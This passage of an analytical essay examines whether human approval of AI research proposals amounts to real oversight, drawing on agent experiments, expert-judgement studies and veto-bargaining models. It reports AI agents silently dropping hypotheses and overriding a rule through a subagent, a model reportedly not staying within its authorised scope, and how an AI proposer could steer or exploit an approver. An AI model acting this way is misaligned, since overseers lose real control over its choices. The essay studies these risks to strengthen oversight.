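The count is rough, because a second coder who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts agreed with the first on the level of autonomy only half the time. The survey also centres on computing and leaves out Robin, though Robin's second list of drugs did depend on measurements in real cells. The finding still matters to people approving proposals, because in most of these loops, as in Co-Scientist's tournament, an internal score may have shaped a proposal before a person sees it.

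### What the approved plan leaves open

Keeping proposals and execution apart works only if the plan determines what is done, and in laboratory science it rarely does. Robin writes outlines of experiments, which a person has to turn into steps that someone can follow. The preprint credited Robin with all the "experimental plans". The abstract of the *Nature* version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), says "experimental directions" instead, which is more accurate.

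Robin had proposed feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, the debris these cells clear away in the eye. The researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. They took the drug doses from published work, using the highest when they found several. Both choices are sensible, but a drug that helps cells swallow beads might do less for the real debris. A high dose makes an effect easier to see, but perhaps harder to reproduce in a patient's eye. Approving Robin's proposal would not have included approving either choice.

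Analysing the data involves choices too. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a person analysing the same experiment got 1.75-fold. The person also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues found there was little of it, so it doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both results favour the drug, but a director deciding whether to spend a year on ripasudil might go ahead at 7.5 and hesitate at 1.75. Without the second analysis, she would have seen only the larger number.

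Results also shape the next proposal. Robin proposed ripasudil after getting the results for the first drugs, so a person who approves one experiment also has a small influence on what the AI proposes next. She can check the data herself to catch a misreading before it affects the next proposals, but then she is doing part of the work she gave to the AI.

### When an agent has only the question

The problem grows when a person approves a question and leaves the rest to an agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is receiving a different kind of data than before. The human authors wrote out each research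 question without hinting at an answer. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and some computing resources to produce a paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the test, the researchers surveyed 11 colleagues, and 9 of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

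The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The problems were mostly in the decisions the agents made in getting from the question to the experiments. The agents came up with hypotheses close to the authors' original ones, then dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither changed course much afterwards. The tabular-data agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "proof by example".

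No person approved these changes of direction. The open agency model makes choosing among hypotheses a separate job, but here the agent proposed a line of work, tested it, dropped it and proposed another, all during what looked from outside like execution. The agents also decided what would count as an answer to the question the human authors had chosen.

The agents' own plans also did little to constrain them. In the personas run, the agent planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration across three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when it had some positive results from the first method. After earlier trial runs had been similarly rushed, the researchers had added a rule that barred the agent from writing for 48 hours, but a subagent (a helper AI) could override it by judging the exploration sufficient. Both papers also exceeded the researchers' strict page limit.

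An AI reviewer read the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but its reviews went to the agent, which responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Even correct criticism has much less effect when it goes only to the planner than when it goes to a person who can pick another plan, as Drexler describes.

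This evidence comes from two papers. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than strangers would be. But a repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software reproduced nearly all the failures, and the researchers plan more runs with newer models. Better judgement might fix the early retreats, but it wouldn't put a person at the points where the research changed direction.

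Abdelmoneum and colleagues saw a similar drift in pAI/MSc, which tries to turn a person's hypothesis into a paper with at most ten human interventions. Earlier versions often kept going after the main results were ready, and sometimes made the work worse or strayed from its scope. The system now has limits on repetition and stops to ask for direction when it predicts that further work will add little. Its gates mostly check that the required files exist and fit together. They can't establish that a proof or finding is correct, and the developers leave that judgment to people.

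The obvious remedy is to make the agent check with a person before it drops a hypothesis, replaces a dataset or changes the measure of success. That would have caught both early retreats in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, and would have required perhaps a dozen short decisions in six days. With hundreds of agents, people would have too many of these decisions to make easily.

### Exceeding the scope, and who sets it

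Taking actions that nobody authorised is a different failure from dropping a hypothesis too early, which is still within what an agent's users allowed. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Written approval doesn't help much against this, because a plan limits only an agent that follows it. Software has to enforce the limits, for example by giving the agent no network access or a budget it can't raise. Drexler's bounded agents depend on such limits. A robot that only fills plates with cells is easy to confine, but an agent doing open-ended research is harder. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a whole virtual computer and the open web, because a researcher who can't install software or look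 things up can't do much. As an agent does more of the research, it needs wider permissions, and the separation protects people less.

The companies that use agents most heavily say that people still decide what to study. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

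Using its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share should be treated with some caution, but only a very large error could explain the whole rise.

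These claims are compatible with each other and with the two rejected papers. Agents that can do all the engineering on someone else's question are plausibly useful interns if a person has defined the task well, which is much of what a research proposal does. But when an agent leads a project for weeks, staff can set its priority at the start and still have little say in where it ends up. Anthropic's index would rise by the same amount whether Claude pursued the questions staff had chosen or switched to easier ones, as the agents in the case studies did.

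## How well do experts judge research proposals?

Requiring an agent to consult a person before dropping a hypothesis helps only if the person can tell whether the hypothesis is worth keeping. *Judgement accuracy*, or r, measures this ability as the correlation between an approver's scores for proposals and the proposals' true quality. An r of 0 means the scores are no better than chance, and an r of 1 means they match the quality perfectly. Few studies have both scores and outcomes for the same proposals, and the largest study of how scientists rate AI proposals has only the scores.

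### Asking scientists about ideas drawn from their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI ideas about questions they had worked on. The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. In the team's example, the puzzle is why people who borrow as a group, with everyone liable if one member defaults, repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that members watch and pressure one another.

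Twenty-six language models then proposed their own hypotheses from the background and the puzzle. To avoid giving away the answer, the researchers discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence too close in meaning to the authors' hypothesis. They gave each author five AI hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. After passing a test on the criteria, the author rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it.

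The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (about 6%) took part. Of these, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled the other invited scientists in age, publications, citations and past use of AI. Scientists with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to take part, and none of those measures would reveal that.

These raters were unusually well informed. They had spent months on the question and had already seen their own data, whereas an approver normally has to decide before any data exist.

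### What made scientists want to adopt an idea

The scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. Bao and colleagues found that, among ideas rated by the same scientist, each additional point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable ideas was somewhat stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, which the researchers attribute to the high cost of failed experiments in the life sciences.

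Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more probable, and they were more willing to adopt them even when all three ratings were equal. The strength of this effect relative to the others depends on the units, though Bao and colleagues call it the strongest single driver of adoption. Their similarity score is 1 for ideas with the same meaning, and a 0.1 rise in the score adds about 0.13 points of willingness, less than half of what one more point for probability adds.

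Some of this preference may come from knowledge, since a scientist whose data had just supported her hypothesis had good reason to think a similar one was true. The preference that remains after controlling for rated quality is harder to defend as good judgement, though people may reasonably prefer work they already know how to do.

Highly cited scientists were less willing than their junior colleagues to adopt AI ideas, even though both groups rated the quality of the ideas about the same. The difference in willingness between the least and most cited scientists in a field averaged 0.16 points. It was largest in social science (0.51) and smaller in medicine (0.12), chemistry (0.07) and biology (0.06). Bao and colleagues think the senior social scientists' scepticism is justified, because raters in social science found the AI ideas less novel, feasible and probable than raters in other fields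 did.

But that justification also consists of ratings. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey shows what scientists want to work on, not whether their judgments were right. If an economist rated an idea's probability 2 out of 9 and the idea later proved correct, her rating would look the same as a sound rejection.

### Ideas that never reached the scientists

The survey team also compared the models' hypotheses with one another. Models that answer without step-by-step reasoning produced very similar ideas for the same paper, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas, but the team could not firmly conclude whether it was as wide as the range of human ideas. A laboratory director who asks three non-reasoning models for ideas may therefore get nearly the same list three times. The scientists in the survey saw more variety than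 she would, because the team had picked the most distinct hypotheses for them.

All 26 models, including those that could search the web, proposed a *null hypothesis* less often than human authors, who rarely do so themselves. A null hypothesis is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Bao and colleagues blame the published record, in which failed experiments seldom appear. They also counted null claims in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without one had been falling, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI writing may have caused the rise, but the timing doesn't prove it.

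In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) expects AI research systems to worsen the literature's bias toward positive results, because they retrieve mostly positive findings, write them up as a confident story and then score the story with another model. The paper's estimates of how much worse are rough, but it cites solid evidence that the bias exists. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, only about 36% gave the same result, and another team could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies. Reviewers had generally accepted these studies after seeing the results, so even seeing results doesn't ensure that experts judge well.

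The lack of null hypotheses limits an approver's choices. Thirty suggestions of drugs that might treat leukaemia will probably not include a proposal to show that a popular drug does nothing, so she would have to ask for one, even if that experiment would save other laboratories years of work.

### Can AI judges predict what experts will say?

If AI judges agreed closely with experts, they could sort proposals before a person looked at them. Bao and colleagues had three models rate proposals on the same criteria the scientists used. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion, even when the model could search the literature or was told to adopt the scientist's perspective. The models scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and urging them to use the extremes changed this only a little.

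The researchers also tested whether the judges could pick which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Judges that scored each idea separately were right 30% to 55% of the time, partly because they often gave both ideas similar scores. Judges asked directly which idea was better were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed with the order of the ideas and the wording of the question.

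A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two ideas a scientist preferred, given the scientist's own hypothesis. On new pairs in biology, it was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. In social science the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%.

To see how much agreement was possible, the team looked at 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, most of them in computing. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The trained model did better than this, but on a different task. The reviewers judged whole papers, often with different people scoring each paper in a pair. The model predicted the choice of a single scientist after seeing that scientist's own hypothesis, and scientists tend to like ideas close to their own.

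The trained model has learned what scientists prefer, including their taste for safe and familiar ideas. A developer who used it to filter proposals would produce lists that experts liked more, but would have no evidence that the ideas were better.

### What 61% agreement implies

Agreement between reviewers also limits how accurate each of them can be. If reviewers' scores follow bell curves, the chance that two of them prefer the same paper is

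agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between their scores. Setting the agreement to 0.61 gives a ρ of about 0.34.

If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34 only because both respond to the paper's quality, each reviewer's scores would correlate with quality at the square root of 0.34, or about 0.58. If reviewers also share a liking for fashionable methods or confident prose, some of the 0.34 comes from that, and the correlation with quality is lower. The limit of 0.58 is approximate, because Bao and colleagues consider 61% a minimum for how much reviewers agree. But it applies to finished papers, and a reviewer of a proposal has less information.

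In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested how often reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and more than half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, later looked up the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but bad at spotting strong ones. If the same is true of research proposals, experts may be more useful for vetoing the worst than for choosing the best.

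### Do better-rated grants do better?

Grant panels are the closest existing parallel to people approving AI proposals, because both judge research before it is done. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even after controlling for the applicant's record and institution.

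Review panels can tell better proposals from worse ones to some extent. However, citation counts often vary by a factor of three or more around the typical value, so a 15% difference in citations amounts to a correlation of only about 0.10 to 0.15. That figure covers only funded applications, which hides some of the panels' skill because they had already turned down the weaker ones. If they funded about the top fifth, the correlation across all applications would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3. This is probably still an underestimate, because citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

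Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a leading research university and compared 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result seems to contradict the 2026 survey, but both could be true, since an expert may see more flaws in proposals from her own field and still favor those that share her particular hypothesis.

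### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

The survey's scientists gave most weight to whether an idea was probably true, so it matters how well experts can predict that. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described the set-up and measurements and asked what happened. Some were multiple choice, and others required an explanation or a number. The experts answered questions in their own specialities, and three-quarters of them had doctorates.

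The experts were right roughly 20% of the time. Fifteen language models, without web access, were right 14% to 26% of the time. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The experts did know when they were likely to be right. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their own ratings, but they too did better on the questions that the experts had rated as more predictable.

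An approver who knows which of her predictions to trust can use them well even if most are poor. She might reject a proposal she is confident will fail and send an uncertain one for a cheap test. But with an overall accuracy of 20%, no more than about a fifth of the questions can have been in the group with 80% accuracy. For the rest, she would usually have to say that someone should run the experiment.

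Experts scored higher in education. In *Edustories* (2026), experts and language models read descriptions of real classroom cases and judged how each turned out. Experts were right 57% to 64% of the time and language models 46% to 58%. The experts' mistakes were mostly optimistic, since they tended to classify failures as short-term successes. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for physics or biology, because the classroom cases had only a few possible answers.

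Experts did no better than chance in one machine learning study. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of methods from published papers and tested whether experts could tell which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs in language processing, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time.

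Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate researcher for each topic, which raised the figure to 60.0%. They call this a ceiling, but it is weak evidence of skill because they picked and scored these researchers on the same answers. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the most accurate would on average get nearly 70% right.

The researchers didn't agree much either. Each matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with an agreement rate of 75.8% at NeurIPS in 2021. But if five people tossed coins, each would match the group's majority 69% of the time.

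A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs, only seven more pairs than the majority vote got right. It scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is much stronger evidence of its accuracy, though no experts attempted the full test. Leading models of the time did no better than chance without the extra training.

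The 45 pairs were chosen to be hard, so experts might do better on ordinary ones. The researchers also found that experts were often misled by mathematically complex methods that performed badly. This is a concern for approvers because an AI can easily add mathematics to a proposal.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The most direct test is to rate ideas, carry out all of them and then rate the results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The team randomly assigned each idea to a researcher who had chosen its topic. These researchers spent an average of about 100 hours on the experiments for each idea and wrote a short paper on it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from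 then scored the papers.

| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| AI ideas, excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower, although the difference was too small to be reliable with 43 projects. The AI ideas' scores also fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. An approver who relied on the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better projects.

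Reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the work was done, they often assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments were successful and thorough, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, nearly all considered how well the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

The AI's proposals were also less realistic about what could be done in three months. It tended to propose recruiting experts or native speakers to rate a model's output, which reviewers found exciting. In six projects, the people doing the work used automatic scoring instead. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

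In most cases, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, excitement beforehand had a moderately negative correlation with excitement afterwards. With 24 ideas, any correlation below about 0.4 could be due to chance, so the sample is too small to distinguish an r of 0 from an r of 0.3. All the ideas were also small projects in one area of AI research, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. Newer models may write more realistic proposals, but also more persuasive ones.

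### Three plausible hypotheses from Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and forms hypotheses. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three of its hypotheses about radiation and cancer, testing in each case whether the genes Kosmos had named did better than genes picked at random from the same data.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control damaged cells. The data showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets gave a relationship at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but with only four cell types in the data, it would be safer to call it unsupported.

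The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT did no better than a typical random gene. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which fewer than 1 in 200 random genes matched.

The third was that the activity of twelve genes would predict which prostate cancer patients relapse after radiotherapy. Among 248 patients, the twelve genes predicted the order of relapse better than 98% of random gene sets did. But 37% of random sets produced at least as large a difference in risk between patients, so Nusrat and Nusrat consider this result uncertain.

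Even in the successful case, they tested CDO1 on the data that Kosmos had already analysed. People have about 20,000 genes, so dozens of others would show an equally strong correlation, and a system that searches for strong correlations will find some. CDO1 is a good candidate for a new experiment, but it is not a confirmed discovery.

An expert reading the three hypotheses would probably have found the first the most convincing, since p53's role in the response to radiation is textbook biology. An approver who favoured ideas that sounded likely, as the scientists in the 2026 survey did, might well have picked that hypothesis, which failed, over the more surprising one about CDO1, which held up. Here the approver didn't need to rely on her judgement, because the data were public and the checks were ordinary statistics. When a test is that easy, it makes more sense to run it than to ask an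 expert.

### A range for r

For one expert judging proposals that nobody has carried out, r is plausibly between 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.25 is a reasonable working figure. The lower end reflects the weak results in machine learning. The upper end allows for the fact that imperfect outcome measures, such as citations, make experts look less accurate than they are. Reviewers reach at most 0.58 on finished papers, so a figure much above 0.4 is hard to believe.

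| Field and task | Evidence | Plausible r |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, which method or project will do well | Experts at chance on 45 hard pairs, weak correlations across 43 completed projects | 0 to 0.3 |
| Biomedicine, grant applications | More citations and patents for better-rated projects | 0.2 to 0.3 for a panel |
| Physics, chemistry and biology, results of single experiments | 5% to 80% right, depending on how predictable the expert thinks the result is | No single figure, since experts do well on a few questions and badly on most |
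| Social science, research ideas | Many ratings, few outcomes | Unknown |

Several experts together should do better than one, because some of their errors cancel out. If each expert has an r of 0.25 and any two experts' scores correlate at 0.34, the average of five experts' scores has an r of about 0.36. Each added expert helps less, and even a very large panel would stay below 0.43, because its members share some of their errors.

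These figures also depend on which proposals the experts see, because good proposals are easier to pick out when some of the others are hopeless. An oncologist might do well at separating the best from the worst of 2,300 drugs but much less well at ordering the thirty that an AI had already ranked highest, which are the ones she would be asked about. None of these studies measured r on a list that an AI had already filtered.

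## How much can a proposer steer people who hold the veto?

An approver can judge well and still get a poor result, because she judges only what the proposer submits. Political economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in votes on public spending, and their models apply fairly directly to research.

### One offer, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes a school board or highway department that proposes a budget, which residents accept or reject in a referendum. Only the agency can make a proposal. If residents vote no, the law sets spending at a fallback level, such as last year's budget or zero.

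The director of our leukaemia laboratory could be in the same position as the residents. Suppose each possible research programme has a number for how far it is from the one she would choose if she knew all the options, so her ideal is 0. The laboratory's current programme is out of date, at 10, and will continue if she refuses a new one. An AI proposes the programme that it (or the company that built it) favours, which is at 9. She can only say yes or no, and she approves because 9 is closer to her ideal than 10.

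She could refuse, she understood the proposal, and she correctly preferred the better of two options. Her approval was meaningful in the sense used so far, but the laboratory gained only one of a possible ten points.

She will accept any proposal she prefers to her fallback. If the current programme were at 5, she would refuse 9 and keep it. Romer and Rosenthal prove that the worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get them to approve. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

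A rule that looks strict can strengthen the proposer if rejecting a proposal means losing something useful. In the 1970s, some US legislators wanted Congress to review every federal programme from a base of zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that this might strengthen the agencies, because Congress would have to accept their proposals or lose useful programmes. A funder that closes a laboratory unless its director approves a new plan by Friday gives the same advantage to whoever writes the plan.

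### Amending, asking again and seeing a range

If the director can amend the proposal, she changes 9 to 0, which removes the proposer's advantage. But to do that, she has to know what the programme at 0 looks like. If she knows only enough to move the plan three points closer to 0, the laboratory ends up at 6.

A rival proposal helps her even if she can't write one herself. Suppose a second AI proposes a programme that errs in the opposite direction, at −4. She prefers it to 9. If the proposers can revise their offers, the first might reply with 3, the second with −2, and so on towards 0, which is why Romer and Rosenthal expect competing proposers to end up at the option the median voter likes best. Competition helps less if the rivals propose similar things. An offer of 8.5 from a second AI is only slightly better for her than 9, and the survey of preprint authors found that many language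 models produce nearly the same ideas.

She could also refuse and wait for a better offer. Suppose a company sells research programmes run by its AI and wants her to spend $10 million. Her ideal is $4 million, and if she refuses, she spends nothing. A company that knows this can ask for $8 million, which is as far above her ideal as zero is below it, so she has no reason to refuse.

Now suppose the company doesn't know whether her ideal is $4 million or $7 million. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) study a proposer who can keep making offers in this situation. In some outcomes of their model, the proposer starts high and comes down quickly, and the approver gets roughly what she wants. In others, the proposer does what they call leapfrogging. The company first offers $4 million, and a director whose ideal is $4 million accepts. A director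 whose ideal is $7 million refuses, so the company concludes that she wants the larger programme and asks for $10 million from then on. She accepts because $10 million is closer to her ideal than zero is, but she is no better off than if she had taken the first offer.

With these figures, the company does better by leapfrogging than by asking for $8 million if it thinks the director's ideal is more than twice as likely to be $7 million as $4 million. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. The right to send a proposal back is therefore worth more to a director with a reputation for holding out.

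The company might instead offer her a range. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer who is unsure what the approver will refuse sometimes does best by offering every option between the fallback and its own ideal. Here that means any sum up to $10 million, and the director picks $4 million or $7 million. The proposer gives her less choice when it thinks she is likely to share its preferences.

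In this model, the approver is protected because the proposer can't be certain what she would refuse. An AI that has learned from her past approvals could predict her refusals more accurately, and a company that wanted to exploit this would have less reason to offer her a range of proposals. This is a drawback of using approval decisions as training data, separate from the risk that the AI will learn to flatter her.

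Whoever sets the order of a panel's votes can steer its decision, even without leaving any proposal off the list. Suppose reviewer 1 ranks three proposals A, B, C from best to worst, reviewer 2 ranks them B, C, A, and reviewer 3 ranks them C, A, B. If the panel votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. With these rankings, whichever proposal is left out of the first vote wins. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concluded that, in a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

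Reviewers can resist by voting strategically. If reviewer 1 realises that A will lose to C, she can vote for B in the first round, and B then beats C. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theory held that strategic voting greatly weakens the agenda setter, but the setter regains influence once the theory covers the more varied agendas real committees use. Reviewers of research rarely vote strategically, so the software that orders their comparisons may influence the outcome more than it would in Congress.

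### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

The director can also lose control when no one makes her a clever offer, because she knows too little to disagree. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority* (the right to decide) from *real authority* (effective control over the decision). In its model, a principal has formal authority, and an agent looks for projects on her behalf. The principal has probability E of learning what all the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e.

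If she knows, she picks her favourite. If only the agent knows, it recommends its own favourite and she approves it, because the projects all look alike to her and some would be very bad. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of studying the projects, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α is the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite.

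Suppose B is $1 million for our director and α is 0.6. She finds time to understand the options in 20% of cases, and the AI understands them in 90%. Her expected gain is $200,000 + $432,000 = $632,000. She signs every approval, but in 72% of cases she approves the AI's choice because she can't tell whether there is a better one. If she studied enough to understand half the cases, her expected gain would rise to $770,000, so the extra study is worthwhile if it costs less than $138,000.

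In this model, the approver rubber-stamps a proposal because she expects to do worse by choosing for herself or by doing nothing. This assumes that the agent's favourite project always does her at least some good, which is a generous assumption about an untested AI. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would harm her. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her information that rules that project out. This works only if she can verify the information. For example, she can check a measurement in a public database, but not an AI's remark that a protein looks promising.

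The model's argument for leaving subordinates alone is much weaker when the subordinate is an AI. A human agent who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a boss may benefit from being too busy to interfere. An AI doesn't put in less effort because a director turns down its ideas, at least if nobody trains it on her refusals.

Urgency also weakens the principal's control. In an extension of the model, she can check a proposal only by delaying it, and the sooner the product will be obsolete, the less she checks. If she trusts the agent enough, she doesn't check at all. A director who believes a rival laboratory is a month ahead will probably approve plans without reading them as carefully as she otherwise would.

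Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of how often approvers say no needs correcting before it can measure real authority, because agents don't propose things they expect their superiors to reject. If our director approves 98% of proposals, we can't tell from that rate alone whether she approves almost anything or the AI has learned what she refuses.

Lupia (1992) models referendums in which voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal and are unsure what the agenda setter wants. Voters can learn from credible endorsements. They also know that getting a measure on the ballot costs money, so they can at least infer that somebody expects to gain from it. Similarly, a colleague who spends a month on a grant application probably believes in the idea. An AI can write thirty applications in an afternoon, so the director can infer almost nothing from the effort behind each one.

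### What choosing from a list adds

An approver has more influence when picking from a list than when answering yes or no, and we can calculate how much. Suppose the true quality of thirty proposals and the director's scores for them both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. A proposal that scores s standard deviations above average will then be, on average, r × s standard deviations above average in quality.

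The highest of thirty scores is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The next four are 1.62, 1.36, 1.18 and 1.03 above it. These five numbers average about 1.45, so the expected gain from picking the top five is

gain = 1.45 × r

in standard deviations of quality.

| Judgement accuracy (r) | Average gain from picking 5 of 30 | Share of the list that a proposal of this quality would beat |
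|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 81% |
| 1 | 1.45 | 93% |

At an r of 0.25, the working figure for a single expert, her choice helps modestly. In the leukaemia result, three of five drugs worked, which could reflect either the oncologists' skill or a high success rate among the thirty candidates. We would expect about 2.9 of the five to work if 40% of the thirty would have worked and the oncologists chose with an r of 0.3, or if 57% would have worked and they chose at random.

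The gain shrinks quickly when the proposals on the list are similar in quality. If the spread of quality halves, each good choice gains half as much. Her r also falls, because her errors stay the same size while the real differences get smaller. An r of 0.3 on the original list becomes about 0.16 on the more uniform one, and the gain falls by about three-quarters, from 0.43 to 0.11 of the original list's standard deviation.

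A moderately accurate ranking doesn't by itself make a list this uniform. If an AI picks the top 30 of 2,300 candidates with an accuracy of 0.5, those 30 still have about 88% of the original spread in quality. Filling the list with near-copies of one idea would shrink that spread far more. The person approving the list also adds less if she relies on the same evidence as the ranking, because she will tend to repeat its mistakes.

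Polished writing is another problem, and its effect depends on how she decides. Suppose her scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, and she approves every proposal that scores at least one standard deviation above average. She approves 16% of proposals, and their average quality is 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. If an AI then improves the prose of every proposal, raising each score by one standard deviation without changing the ideas, she approves half of them, and their average quality falls to 0.24.

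If she had to pick five of thirty proposals, the same polish would not change her choice, because it would raise all the scores equally. Polish distorts the choice only when it is uneven. If its effect varied between proposals as much as her scores did without it, and was unrelated to quality, her r would drop from 0.3 to 0.21 and her gain from 0.43 to 0.31. If the weakest ideas got the most polish, she might do worse than chance. A fixed number of places is a fairly good defence against proposals that all sound wonderful, but it forces her to approve five even when none deserves it, unless she may leave places empty.

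### Counting the choices

Consider the leukaemia search as a cut from 2,300 drugs to 30, which the AI made, and then from 30 to five, which the oncologists made. The number of possible lists shows how much each cut settled. A choice among N equally likely options settles log₂ N bits of uncertainty:

log₂ (ways to choose 30 from 2,300) ≈ 227 bits

log₂ (ways to choose 5 from 30) ≈ 17 bits

By this count the AI made 93% of the selection, but the count doesn't measure how good its choices were. Picking thirty drugs at random would also settle 227 bits without improving the list. Any oncologist would presumably have rejected many of the drugs the AI rejected. People also wrote the research goal, so they deserve some of the credit for the first cut.

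The gain in quality is a better measure than the number of bits settled. If the AI's ranking and the oncologists both had an accuracy of 0.3 and made unrelated errors, the AI's cut would raise average quality by about 0.77 standard deviations and the oncologists' cut by about 0.40. The AI would have settled thirteen times as many bits but added only about twice as much quality. If its ranking were no better than chance, the oncologists would have added all of the gain with their 17 bits.

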